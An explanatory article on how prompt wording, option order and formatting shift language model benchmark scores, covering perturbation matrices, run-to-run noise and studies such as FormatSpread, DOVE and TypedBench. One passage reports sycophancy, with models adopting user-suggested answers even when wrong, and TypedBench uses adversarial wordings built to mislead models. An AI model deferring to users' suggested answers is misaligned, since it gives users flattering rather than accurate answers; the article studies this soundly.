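# How prompt framing changes language model answers, and why the highest-scoring framing is not always the most reliable

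## Prompts, framings and scores

A language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text continues, and a prompt is the text that a person or another program gives it to continue. Prompt sensitivity is the degree to which the model's output depends on the prompt's exact wording. A model asked for the boiling point of ethanol usually gives the same figure whether or not the request begins with "please", but not always. Over a few hundred test questions, such exceptions can change its score by several points. Researchers and companies use these scores to choose models, and often to choose prompts as well.

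### From a template to an accuracy figure

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Testers usually write one prompt template, the fixed text around each question, and a program inserts the questions one by one. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, used twelve templates for multiple-choice questions. The plainest contains the question, the four options and the word "Answer:". Others open with a polite request or tell the model that it is a very helpful AI assistant. A framing is one particular way of putting a task to a model, including its wording, layout, order and tone, so it covers more than the template. For example, reversing the answer options changes the framing even if the template stays the same.

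A common method of marking multiple-choice answers, described in *Mind the Gap* (2025), is to end the prompt with "Answer:" and read off the probability that the model assigns to each option letter as the next piece of text. The most probable letter counts as the model's choice. Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly, so 410 right out of 500 gives 82%. Other tests let the model write freely, and then either a program searches the reply for the right string or a second language model, called a judge model, marks it. Marking by a fixed rule, whether text matching or letter probabilities, is called heuristic scoring. It can miss a right answer in an unexpected form. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) traced much of the reported prompt sensitivity to heuristic scoring.

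An accuracy figure therefore depends on the model, the framing and the marking method. Even the placement of a space can change it. Models process text as tokens, which may be a word, part of a word, or a letter with a space in front of it. Testers disagree on whether to treat the space after "Answer:" as part of the prompt or as part of the letter that follows, and for Llama 3.1 a "D" with a leading space is a different token from a bare "D". *Mind the Gap* compared the two conventions on 15 open models with MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions from 57 fields. Joining the space to the letter raised every model's accuracy, by 0.1 to 2.5 points. On another dataset, one large model gained more than 11 points.

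### Why a text predictor reacts to wording

The model splits the prompt into tokens, turns each token into a list of numbers, adds information about its position, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the numbers at every position using those at earlier positions. The model then uses the numbers at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. No step reduces the prompt to its meaning alone, so adding even a comma changes the numbers the calculation starts from.

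One might hope that the layers pull prompts with the same meaning back together, much as an image classifier pulls together different pictures of a cat. Liu and Chu checked this on models of up to 4 billion parameters. Their tool is an approximate ceiling on how far the log probability of a given next token can differ between two prompts:

difference in log probability ≤ (sensitivity of the output to the internal state) × (distance between the two internal states)

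In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between same-meaning prompts grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The sensitivity term fell too slowly to offset this, so the ceiling rose. A high ceiling allows a difference but doesn't guarantee one, so the researchers also copied the internal state of one prompt into the run of the other. On Qwen1.5-4B, the average gap in log probability was 2.49 without copying, roughly a twelvefold difference in probability. It fell to 1.66 when the copy was made a quarter of the way through the layers, and to 0.73 at three quarters. Some of that fall is due to the procedure itself, because a late copy leaves few layers in which the two runs can diverge again. The models are also small and old by current standards.

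A shift in probability doesn't always change the answer. If the probability of the correct letter drops from 0.90 to 0.70, it is still the most likely choice. But if the correct letter is at 0.36 and the next most likely is at 0.34, a very small shift toward the second letter is enough to change the answer.

Two accounts attribute the effect to training. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argues that models learn from language rather than ideas, so the way an idea is worded should matter. *Language Models* (2023), a guide for lay readers, adds that a prompt works best when it resembles text from the model's training, which is why trying several wordings can help. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measured 50 open models and found less sensitivity in larger models, in those with supervised fine-tuning (further training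 on example answers), and when the prompt included worked examples. They also found that small edits could severely disrupt a model's internal computation without changing its output. An answer that stays the same after one rewording may therefore be less stable than it appears.

### Three kinds of change

A perturbation is a deliberate change to a prompt, made to see whether the answer changes. A changed answer can mean different things depending on what the tester altered.

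Some perturbations are meaning-preserving, which means they change neither the task nor the correct answer for a competent reader. Changing the layout, substituting synonyms and reordering the options usually preserve meaning. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) described the same gamble as a "50% chance of 20 Tokens" and as one that pays 20 tokens 5 times in 10. If a model's choice changes with the description, it has reacted to a difference in wording that it should ignore.

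It is difficult to make sure that a paraphrase keeps the original meaning. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a model write paraphrases and discarded those too close to the original wording. They then checked the rest with a judge model and a separate test that each version implied the other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and found that the two questions had exactly the same meaning in 92 to 98% of cases. Although that rate is high, a few of the changed answers in such a study may be correct responses to a question whose meaning had changed.

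Other perturbations add a hint. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, added sentences such as "I believe the answer is {option}" to factual questions. The hint doesn't change the right answer, but it gives the model new information, so a change of answer is not necessarily an error. In a comparison where half of the suggestions were correct, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 did so 21% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, which is better evidence, Sonnet 5's rate rose to 98%, but Opus 5's rose only to 27%. Hints can still do harm. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), accuracy fell in every configuration when a wrong answer was presented as the user's own opinion, with a reason attached.

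A statement about the setting also works as a hint. *VirtualCrime* (2026) questioned models about their conduct in a crime simulation, and some prompts included the claim that a user carries out the model's plans in the real world. With that claim and another about responsibility, Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals rose from 4.5% to 73.2% of runs. Six models from other developers never refused under any version of the prompt.

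A third possibility is that the edit changes the task. *FramingQA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who wants to bring a small claim against a chain store. The correct answer to "Is this a courts question?" is yes, but the correct answer to "This is not a courts question, correct?" is no. A model that answers "yes" to both looks consistent but gets the second question wrong.

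The sorting takes judgement. Mikaelson and colleagues treat a line in the prompt saying that a financial adviser will review the answer as irrelevant to a choice between gambles. Many people would choose more cautiously if they were told this, so one could equally call it a hint.

### One high score against four steady ones

A perturbation matrix is a table of results from running the same questions under every chosen framing, usually on several models. The one below covers a single model and uses invented numbers. It includes each framing in its original wording and in three light rewordings that preserve the meaning.

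| Invented scores (%) | As written | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing A | 84 | 70 | 66 | 76 | 74 | 18 |
| Framing B | 80 | 79 | 81 | 80 | 80 | 2 |

Spread is the highest score minus the lowest over a set of framings. It is 84 − 66 = 18 for A and its rewordings, and 81 − 79 = 2 for B and its rewordings. A tester who tried only the two original wordings would pick A, which has the highest single score in the table. B is the safer choice because A leads only in its exact original wording, and every rewording of A scores below the worst version of B.

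Rewordings of the template matter less if A's exact wording is what will go into use, but the prompt will still vary because users will word their questions differently. A's lead of 84 to 80 is also small. If each score came from 100 questions, chance in which questions were included would give each score a standard error of about 4 points, as large as the lead. The best of several noisy scores also tends to overstate the true performance of the framing that achieved it.

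### The same average from different answers

Spread compares totals, so it misses changes that cancel out. Suppose, again with invented results, that one model answers ten questions under two framings.

| Invented results | Questions 1–2 | Questions 3–8 | Questions 9–10 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing C | right | right | wrong | 80% |
| Framing D | wrong | right | right | 80% |

Both framings score 80%, so the spread is zero, yet correctness changes on four of the ten questions, the most possible at those scores. The flip rate, which is the share of questions whose answer changes when the framing changes, is also 40% here. It can exceed the share of questions whose correctness changes, since a model may swap one wrong answer for another. Each question gets a right answer under at least one framing, but only six get one under both.

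Faghih and colleagues found the same pattern in real tests of 13 models on four benchmarks. Accuracy typically differed by 0 to 5 points between the original questions and their paraphrases. In the most striking case, a small Qwen 3 model on TruthfulQA, accuracy did not change, but for 23% of the questions the result on the original wording differed from the most common result across all the wordings. Answers were marked correct, incorrect or not attempted, so some of those differences may be between incorrect and not attempted. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems where this complication does not arise, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 scored 90.8% on the original wording and 90.7% by majority vote across wordings. It was right under some wordings and wrong under others on 23% of the problems.

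Kim and colleagues score more strictly, counting a case as correct only if the model answers every variant of it correctly. Nine open models had strong average accuracy but got almost no cases right by this measure. Part of that gap comes from the number of variants. Each case in the yes/no part has at least 54, and a model that got each variant right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 54 right in only about 6% of cases. All-correct figures are therefore comparable only between tests with similar numbers of variants.

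A low flip rate doesn't prove quality either, because a model that always picks option A never flips as long as the options stay in the same order. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that most models' answers varied with the phrasing of the question, and that the most consistent models were often among the less accurate.

### Repeated runs and rankings

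Run-to-run variation is the difference between answers when the same prompt is sent more than once. Some of it is deliberate, because models normally draw each token at random from the predicted probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the model should always take the most probable token, but rounding in the arithmetic, parallel computation and the grouping of requests on the server still produce differences. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software problems, and the best and worst of ten identical runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. A one-letter answer should vary less, because agents work in many steps and an early difference can grow. Still, this variation alone could explain framing B's spread of 2 points, though it could hardly explain framing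 A's spread of 18.

To attribute a change in output to the wording, a tester must therefore repeat the unchanged prompt as well. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), GPT-4o mini at temperature 0 produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with identical prompts and 57% with altered ones. Without the repeats, a tester could have attributed the full 57% to the wording. These figures count differences in text, many of which may not change the answer. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) calls repetition a stricter condition than perturbation because the prompt, data and settings all stay fixed.

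Mikaelson and colleagues borrow two terms from psychological testing for this distinction. Test-retest reliability concerns repeats of one prompt, and parallel-forms reliability concerns different versions that should measure the same thing. They looked for the sure payment that a model treats as equal to an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. Over repeated runs, that value had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens for Claude Opus 5 and at most 0.034 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rewriting the text also changed the value much more for Opus 5 than for the others. The paper describes Opus 5 as the more stable model, but its figures measure variation, so the higher figures for Opus 5 mean it was less stable. These results come from a single gamble, and near-perfect consistency on it may not carry over to harder questions.

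When a matrix covers several models, readers often want to know whether the models keep their order. A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 for complete reversal to 1 for identical order. Kendall's tau takes every pair of models, subtracts the number of pairs that swap places from the number that do not, and divides by the total number of pairs. Spearman's rho is based on how far each model moves in the ranking. The 15 models in *Mind the Gap* form 105 pairs, and by its published scores only two pairs swap when the space moves, so tau is (103 − 2) / 105, or 0.96. One of those swaps is at the top, where Qwen 2.5 72B overtakes Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, so a rank correlation close to 1 does not guarantee that the same model stays first.

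### What "reliable" can mean

In the cases that follow, "reliable" can mean three things: a framing's score recurs on new questions of the same kind, its score holds when the framing is reworded, or its advantage holds on measures other than the one used to choose it. A framing that is reliable in one sense may not be reliable in the others. Framing B's score holds under rewording, but its four scores come from one set of questions and one measure. *Mind the Gap* reports a small real example of two measures disagreeing. Joining the space to the letter raised Llama 3.1 70B Instruct's accuracy from 82.3% to 82.6%, but its calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, also grew from 3.9 to 4.9 points.

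## How a perturbation matrix is built: reordering multiple-choice options

Option order is a convenient example for showing how to build a perturbation matrix. A tester can list four answer options in 24 different orders, and the same option is correct in all of them, so nobody has to judge whether the meaning has changed, as they would with a paraphrase. If the model's answer changes, the cause must be either the new order or run-to-run variation, which the tester can measure separately.

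Reordering can break some questions. "Both A and B" refers to other options by letter, so it can become false when those options move, and "All of the above" makes sense only at the end of a list. *LANTERN* (2026), a test of how models perform on altered benchmarks, adds such options deliberately. One version replaces a wrong option with "None of These", and another replaces the correct one, so the model has to reject every specific answer to get the question right. That edit changes the task, so a drop in accuracy after it means something different from a drop after reordering. A tester who wants to study order alone should leave out questions with such options.

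### Early results on option order

In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) reordered the options on five benchmarks, including a set of common-sense questions and the MMLU questions on abstract algebra, chemistry and law. They compared GPT-4 with InstructGPT, an earlier model, partly to test whether larger models are more robust. The order of the options affected both models' answers.

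In the same year, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, looked for the cause. They concluded that models mainly favour particular option labels, for example giving "A" more probability than "C" regardless of the text beside them. They also found a preference for certain positions in the list, but it was less regular and depended on the model and the task. Their correction, PriDe, estimates how strongly a model favours each label and removes that preference from the predicted probabilities. It doesn't require the correct answers.

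*Can multiple-choice questions really be useful in detecting the abilities of LLMs?* (2024) describes a more controlled version of the experiment. The correct answer was always D, and the researchers swapped only the first two options. They compared the two sets of answers with a chi-squared test, which estimates how likely a difference in counts would be by chance. The order significantly affected the answers, and the accuracy gaps were larger for GPT-3.5-turbo than for GPT-4.

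Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, made small changes to popular multiple-choice benchmarks and found that models moved by up to 8 places on a leaderboard. They varied how the model's answer was read off as well as the order of the options, so the 8-place maximum doesn't measure the effect of order alone.

### Four rotations and four identical calls

In *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks*, Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) measured how often answers change when the options are reordered and when the same prompt is repeated. They tested JEV (version jev-1.13.0), a commercial model from TypeSafe that takes a passage and a question with fixed options and returns a probability for each option in a single pass. JEV doesn't write text, so a marking program has no reply to misread, which removes one source of apparent prompt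 sensitivity. The main part of the audit took 19,060 calls and cost 57 cents. However, results from one proprietary system of this type may not carry over to models that write their answers.

The questions came from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a benchmark on biological, chemical and cyber security designed to test methods for removing dangerous knowledge from models. For the order test, the researchers used the 1,987 cyber questions and the 1,273 biology questions, all with four options. They sent each question in four cyclic rotations: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Each option text therefore appears once in every position. The letters stay in place, so the text that was beside A in the first rotation is beside D in the second. Before comparing answers, the researchers converted each one back to the original option text.

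They also sent every question four times in exactly the same form, and shuffled the calls so that repeats of a question were never consecutive.

| Results for JEV | WMDP-Cyber | WMDP-Bio |
|---|---|---|
| Questions whose answer changed over four identical calls | 9.2% | 2.4% |
| Questions whose answer changed over four rotations | 37.4% | 10.6% |
| Highest minus lowest accuracy over the rotations | 0.8 points | 1.3 points |

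More than a third of the cyber questions received different answers depending on how the options were rotated, but accuracy changed by less than a percentage point because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

The biology answers were much steadier, probably because JEV is better at biology. It answered 85.2% of the biology questions correctly, compared with 63.4% of the cyber questions.

Unstable answers were also more often wrong. On WMDP-Cyber, JEV got 62.5% of the unstable questions wrong with the options in their original order, against 21.3% of the stable ones. Some of this difference is built into the measure, because there is only one way to be right every time but several ways to be wrong. The researchers simulated a model with the same accuracy and consistency as JEV but no preference for any position. It was 5.4 times as likely to get an unstable question wrong as a stable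 one, compared with 2.9 times for JEV. Users can still treat disagreement between rotations as a sign that an answer is doubtful, but these figures don't show that reordering causes the errors.

### Why the two percentages don't subtract cleanly

Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares subtract 9.2 from 37.4 and attribute the remaining 28.2 points to option order. By this estimate, run-to-run variation accounts for about a quarter of the instability. The estimate is reasonable but rough, because it treats the percentages in the table as if they added up the way the variances of independent sources do (variance measures how widely results scatter around their average). The percentages count questions with at least one change among four answers, and a question counts once whether noise, order or both changed its answer.

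The estimated effect of order depends on how much the questions it affects overlap with those affected by noise. Suppose noise alone would change the answers to 9.2% of the questions. If order affects an entirely separate group, that group makes up 28.2% of the questions. If noise and order act independently, order must affect 31.1%, because 1 − (1 − 0.092) × (1 − 0.311) = 0.374. If every question affected by noise is also sensitive to order, order affects the full 37.4%. The overlap is probably considerable, since both noise and reordering can easily change the answer when two options are almost tied.

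The four identical calls all used the same option order, but the noise could vary between rotations, because a question with a clear winner in one order may be a near tie in another. Both percentages also depend on the number of calls, because each extra call is another chance for the answer to change.

To address the first complication, the researchers sent 500 questions from each set three times in every rotation. On WMDP-Cyber, disagreement was 7.8% within a rotation and 37.8% between rotations. On WMDP-Bio, disagreement was 3.8 times as high between rotations as within them. Order is clearly the larger influence. One could estimate its share of the variance by comparing how much the probability of the correct option for each question varies within rotations and between them. The audit used only 4 of the 24 possible orders, so the answers to more questions would probably have changed if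 it had used them all.

### First in the list, or labelled A?

On WMDP-Cyber, JEV chose the first option 34.8% of the time, although that option was correct for only 26.6% of the questions. The preference was strongest when the model was unsure. When its highest probability was below 0.5, it chose the first option 42.5% of the time, about twice as often as that option was correct. The preference disappeared when its highest probability was 0.9 or more, so the first position seems to work as a tie-breaker. The researchers found the preference on three of the eight datasets where they could test for it, but not on WMDP-Bio.

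In an ordinary prompt the first option is always labelled A, so we can't tell from these figures whether the model favours the position or the letter. Rotation doesn't help, because it moves the option texts but leaves the A at the top. When the researchers replaced the letters with symbols that have no alphabetical order, the model still chose the first position 36.1% of the time. When they instead shuffled the letters so that A could appear anywhere in the list, the model chose the first position 30.5% of the time and the letter A 31.2% of the time.

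They conclude that the preference is mainly for the position, with a weaker contribution from the letter. The run with symbols supports this well, since the effect remained without any letter A. The run with shuffled letters is less clear, and on its own would suggest that position and letter matter about equally. Either way, the result differs from that of Zheng and colleagues, who found labels to be the main cause in models that generate text, so a tester can't assume that the explanation for one model holds for another.

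In the audit, averaging JEV's probabilities over the four rotations raised its accuracy on WMDP-Cyber from 63.3% to 67.1%. To check whether four calls helped simply by smoothing out noise, the researchers also averaged four identical calls. This raised accuracy by only 0.5 points, too small a gain to distinguish from zero, so the improvement came from varying the order. Using all four rotations only for the 40% of questions on which JEV was least confident gave 67.0%, with an average of 2.2 calls per question instead of four. On WMDP-Bio, where there was little instability to remove, averaging over rotations brought no clear gain.

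### When order changes the total as well

Order can matter far more when the model has to combine many pieces of information. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave 15 models lists of 2,000 items and asked which of two labels applied to most of them, such as whether more texts were positive or negative. In each list, 1,100 items had the majority label and 900 had the other. The researchers used only items that two of the models had classified correctly one at a time, so the individual judgements should have been easy. They then arranged each list in seven ways, some of which put the majority items first, last or in the middle.

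For every model, accuracy differed by at least 40 points between the best and worst arrangements. For Gemma 4 26B A4B and Llama 4 Maverick, the difference was about 90 points. Models generally did best when the majority items came first, and over half did worst when those items were in the middle. The researchers read 222 reasoning traces that led to wrong answers. In 72% of them, the model mainly mentioned consecutive items from the start of the list, usually stopping within the first 200. If the 900 minority items come first, a model that uses only the first 200 items misses the majority items entirely. This pattern fits the errors, although a reasoning trace may not record everything the model computes.

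The gaps probably overstate the effect somewhat, because the researchers picked out the best and worst arrangements after seeing the results. Most arrangements had 30 runs per model, from five tasks, two choices of majority label and three sets of items. With so few runs, chance alone would typically have produced a gap of 20 to 25 points even if all seven arrangements had been equally good. The observed gaps are well above that, and their common direction across models is hard to attribute to chance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.7 gave no usable answer in about 90% of runs or more, so their gaps are very weak evidence. Prompts that told the model to process every item, or suggested counting in groups, did not consistently improve results in the three models the researchers tried them on.

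Accuracy changed much more here than in the JEV audit because the two tests arranged the correct answers differently. In WMDP, the correct options are spread over all four positions, so a preference for the first position helps on some questions and hurts on others. Rotating the options mostly changes which questions are helped or hurt. Chen and colleagues put the majority items in the same part of the list in every run of a given arrangement, so a preference for early items shifts accuracy in the same direction in all of those runs.

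### Planning the comparison

The tester first chooses which aspects of the prompt to vary, called dimensions, and a set of values for each. Option order is one dimension, and ABCD and BCDA are two of its values. Good dimensions are those that vary in real use or could plausibly affect a decision about the model. A study may vary only one dimension, as the tool FormatSpread does with formatting.

Each value then needs a check that it preserves the meaning, and the tester should record how many candidates fail.

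Every cell of the matrix should use the same questions. If two framings were tested on different questions, part of the difference in their scores could come from one set being harder. Using the same questions also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose two framings each score about 80% on the same 500 questions, and switching from one to the other turns 30 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right. The net loss is 2 points, with a standard error of about 1.4 points. With two separate sets of 500 questions, the standard error would be about 2.5 points.

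The tester should plan from the start to run identical prompts more than once, and to do so for several framings rather than only the original, because the amount of noise may differ between them. The tester should also shuffle the calls or alternate between framings. If all the calls for one framing run on Monday and all the calls for another run on Tuesday, an overnight change to a hosted model will look like an effect of the prompt.

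Every model should receive every framing. Running each model with the prompt its developer recommends may be fair for some purposes, but it can't show whether one model is less sensitive to framing than another.

Before looking at any results, the tester should decide which framings to include, which measure is primary and how to treat unusable replies. A matrix with dozens of cells offers many possible comparisons, and some will look impressive by chance. The treatment of unusable replies can also change a score greatly. Chen and colleagues compute accuracy from valid answers only, so MiniMax M2.7's figure of 36.1% is based on about one run in twenty. Counting the other runs as errors would give a figure below 2%. Both methods are defensible, but a tester who chooses between them after seeing the results can pick the more convenient figure.

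Finally, the margin of error should reflect the number of questions. Sixty framings with two repeats on 500 questions produce 60,000 answers. If these were independent, the margin would be about 0.4 points for an accuracy near 50%. But answers to the same question tend to agree. If the model answers each question in nearly the same way every time, the margin is close to the 4.4 points or so expected from 500 independent answers.

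A common solution is the bootstrap, which Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares used for the differences in accuracy they measured. A program draws a new set of questions at random from the originals, allowing repeats, and keeps all the answers to each question together. It recalculates the result and repeats the process, 2,000 times in their study. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the recalculated results.

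### One dimension at a time, or every combination

Suppose a tester has 5 wordings, 4 option orders and 3 formats, and wants to run 500 questions twice in each framing. A full crossing uses every combination, which makes 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 framings and 60 × 500 × 2 = 60,000 calls for each model.

The smaller design starts from one baseline framing and changes one dimension at a time. It uses the baseline, 4 other wordings, 3 other orders and 2 other formats, which makes 10 framings and 10,000 calls. It can't detect interactions, where the effect of one dimension depends on the value of another. The invented scores below contain an interaction.

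| Invented scores (%) | Original order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 80 | 78 |
| Wording 2 | 79 | 60 |

A tester who starts from wording 1 and the original order, and changes one dimension at a time, finds that reversing the order lowers the score by 2 points and changing the wording lowers it by 1 point. Adding the two losses predicts a score of 77% for both changes together. The actual score is 60%, but testing one change at a time leaves out that combination.

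A full crossing also lets the tester average each wording over all 12 combinations of order and format, so the comparison between wordings doesn't depend on one arbitrary baseline. Changing one dimension at a time still works well as a first screening, particularly when calls are expensive. A compromise is to run a random sample of the 60 combinations, which gives fair averages for each dimension but leaves many specific combinations untested.

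Framings can also interact with individual questions. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) studied four models and found that a prompt template was rarely the best or the worst for all questions. On average, the combination of template and question accounted for 54% of the variability in single-question results, and on two of the tasks it accounted for more than 70%. Testers can detect such interactions only if they save the answer to every question in every cell. They also need to run each cell more than once, because a single run can't distinguish an interaction from noise.

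### DOVE, PromptSuite and TypedBench

Habba, Arviv and colleagues (2025), in *DOVE*, used every combination of 6 ways of labelling the options, 7 separators between options, 6 option orders and 13 instruction wordings, each with and without worked examples, for a total of 6,552 framings. With 100 questions from each of 78 datasets, a full run comes to about 51 million prompts per model. They tested open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which took about 5,000 hours of GPU time and would have cost more than $25,000 on a cloud service. They left out commercial chatbots because of the expense and because providers may alter prompts without saying so.

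To isolate one dimension, the researchers averaged accuracy over all values of the others. Changing the instruction wording shifted the average for the model Mistral by 8 points. The best labels also depended on the model. OLMoE did best with Greek letters, which ranked third for Mistral, so a test that used only Greek letters would have favored OLMoE. Worked examples made the scores vary less but didn't remove the sensitivity to framing, and there were some questions that a model got wrong under every framing.

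The largest accuracy range in DOVE was on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, where one model scored from 1% to 99% depending on the prompt. At least one of the six option orders puts the correct answer first in every question. A model that always chose the first option would score 100% with that order, and close to zero with an order that never puts the correct answer first. Part of the range may therefore come from a fixed preference for one position, exposed by an order that a real benchmark would never use. A range over 6,552 framings also includes the most extreme of them, so it isn't comparable with the spread over four rotations.

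The researchers used the data to compare ways of choosing a good prompt from a limited sample. Choosing the value with the best average score on each dimension separately worked better than choosing the best single prompt they had observed, which became reliable only after tens of millions of samples. The first method ignores interactions between dimensions, but its averages are much less noisy than any single prompt's score.

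DOVE's dimensions don't include repeats of an identical prompt, so testers can't use its results to separate run-to-run variation from the effects of framing. Most testers also couldn't afford to build a dataset that large. PromptSuite, a 2025 software framework, helps them build smaller sets of framings for their own tasks. It splits a prompt into parts, such as the instruction and the worked examples, and generates variations of each.

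In *Typedbench*, Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) were more careful about which framings they grouped together. They tested the version of JEV used in the audit, along with five smaller checkpoints that also return probabilities instead of text. One task is to set the priority of a customer's support request. The question states the rule, which is that priority equals the urgency of the problem, plus one if the customer is angry, plus one if the customer has an enterprise account. A program writes the requests and uses this rule to work out the correct answers. Because the requests are new, a model can't have memorised the answers.

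The researchers fixed all the wordings before the evaluation and grouped them by purpose. The friendly framings are the standard wording, five paraphrases written by people, and versions that spell out the criteria. The adversarial framings leave the correct answer unchanged but are written to mislead the model. TypedBench reports the median, lowest and highest accuracy across the friendly framings, and lists each adversarial result separately. A single range covering both groups would depend largely on how cleverly someone had tried to trick the model. The friendly range is a better guide to the accuracy ordinary users will see, and the adversarial results show how far someone who wants wrong answers can lower it.

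On ticket priority, JEV's accuracy differed by 24 points between its best and worst friendly framings, and adversarial wordings lowered it further. The range was 12 to 18 points for three other models, and 15 and 7 points for the remaining two. Those two were barely more accurate than always giving the most common answer, so their narrower ranges are not a sign of quality.

Sharma and colleagues argue that the failures come from the models, because a small classifier trained on similar requests answered every question correctly. But that classifier was given only the request, without the rule. Its success shows that the requests contain enough information, but not whether all the restatements of the rule are equally clear.

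Hosted models can change without notice, so the researchers start each TypedBench session by running the same 200 items and comparing the answers with those from the last accepted run. If the answers have drifted, they don't combine the new results with the old ones. TypedBench also tests three shuffled option orders per item. But for two general language models included for comparison, it used every wording in the original order only and sent each identical prompt once. That part of the matrix can't show whether wording and order interact, or how much answers vary between identical runs.

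For JEV, reordering the options changed many individual answers but hardly changed accuracy, while rewording a rule changed accuracy by 24 points. These results come from different tasks, so they don't establish that wording matters more than order. A tester could find out which matters more for a given task by trying every combination of wording and option order on the same questions, running each identical prompt more than once.

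## Changes of formatting alone

Some of TypedBench's wordings restated the rule or spelled out the criteria, which changed the prompt's content as well as its form. A stricter test keeps every word and changes only the formatting, for example by replacing a colon with a dash, "Passage" with "PASSAGE", or the letters that label the options with Roman numerals. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) brought this problem to wide attention in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, which reported that such changes could shift a model's accuracy on a task by up to 76 points.

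They tested three sizes of LLaMA-2, two Falcon models and GPT-3.5 on 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of language tasks with human-written instructions. Every task was either multiple choice or classification with a few possible labels.

### Which formats count as equivalent

FormatSpread, the researchers' tool, generates formats from a grammar, which is a set of rules for assembling a prompt from parts. The basic part is a field, which has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a slot for the text. The grammar joins fields with a line break or other spacing. For lists of options, it also sets a numbering style (A, B, C or I, II, III) and a wrapper, such as (A) or [A].

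Two formats are equivalent if they have the same fields in the same order with the same descriptor words. They may differ in capitals, separators, spacing and numbering. The researchers wrote the grammar by hand, so they didn't need a judge model to check whether the meaning had stayed the same. They also excluded combinations that people would be unlikely to write, such as a line break after each descriptor when the fields themselves share a line. Worked examples in the prompt follow the same format as the question, and if the instruction refers to the options by letter, the program updates it to match.

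A single formatting edit can have a very large effect on accuracy. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6% on a task that sorts passages into four kinds of stereotype. Random guessing among four equally common labels would score 25%, so a model that scores 4.3% is making systematic errors. It may be giving nearly every passage the same, rarely correct label. On another task, replacing Roman numerals with letters raised accuracy from 36.0% to 61.4%.

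The researchers chose these examples for their striking effects. Across all 53 tasks, 11% of single edits changed accuracy by 5 points or more when the researchers scored answers by the probability of each option, and 24% did when they checked whether the model's text began with the expected answer.

### Searching 320 formats on a fixed budget

Finding a task's exact spread across 320 formats and 1,000 questions would take 320,000 evaluations, each testing one question in one format. The researchers set a limit of 40,000. Dividing these equally would give each format 125 questions and a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points at 50% accuracy, so a mediocre format could easily score highest by chance.

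FormatSpread instead uses Thompson sampling, a method for dividing a limited number of trials among competing options:

1. The program draws 320 equivalent formats at random. For each one it keeps a Beta distribution, a curve showing which accuracies are plausible given the right and wrong answers so far. The curve is wide at first and narrows as results come in.
2. It draws one random accuracy from each curve and selects the format with the highest draw.
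3. It tests that format on a small batch of questions that the format hasn't yet had, and updates its curve.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has used half the budget.
5. It spends the other half looking for the worst format, selecting the lowest draw each time. The results from the first half still count.

Suppose one format has 12 right answers out of 20 and another has 60 out of 100. Both score 60%, but the first has a wider curve because it has been tested less. It will more often produce a very high draw, so the program tests it further. A format with 5 right out of 20 will rarely produce a higher draw than either, so the program tests it little more.

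The researchers compared three methods on 31 tasks with a slightly larger budget of 51,200 evaluations. For each method, they measured the real difference on all the data between the formats it had picked as best and worst. Thompson sampling came within 1 point of the true spread, and equal division came within 4. The third method, which favours formats whose accuracy is still uncertain, missed by up to 11 points.

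A simpler search would start from a good format and keep making small improvements, but that works only if similar formats tend to have similar scores. The researchers tested this with chains of three formats, each one edit away from the last. Accuracy rose or fell steadily along about 33% of the chains, the same share expected if the three scores were in random order.

### The typical task and the worst one

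| Spread over 320 formats, in accuracy points | LLaMA-2-70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the 53 tasks | 17.1 | 6.4 |
| Mean of the 53 tasks | 22.1 | 11.0 |
| Level reached by a quarter of the tasks | 29.2 | 14.8 |
| Maximum | 87.6 | 56.2 |

For GPT-3.5, half the tasks had a spread of 6.4 points or less, while the maximum, from a single task, was almost nine times the median. The median is more useful to someone about to use a model on an ordinary task, but the upper end matters more to someone who needs a guarantee for one particular task. The maximum also tends to grow as researchers add tasks, because each new task is another chance of an extreme result. The means are well above the medians because a minority of tasks have very large spreads.

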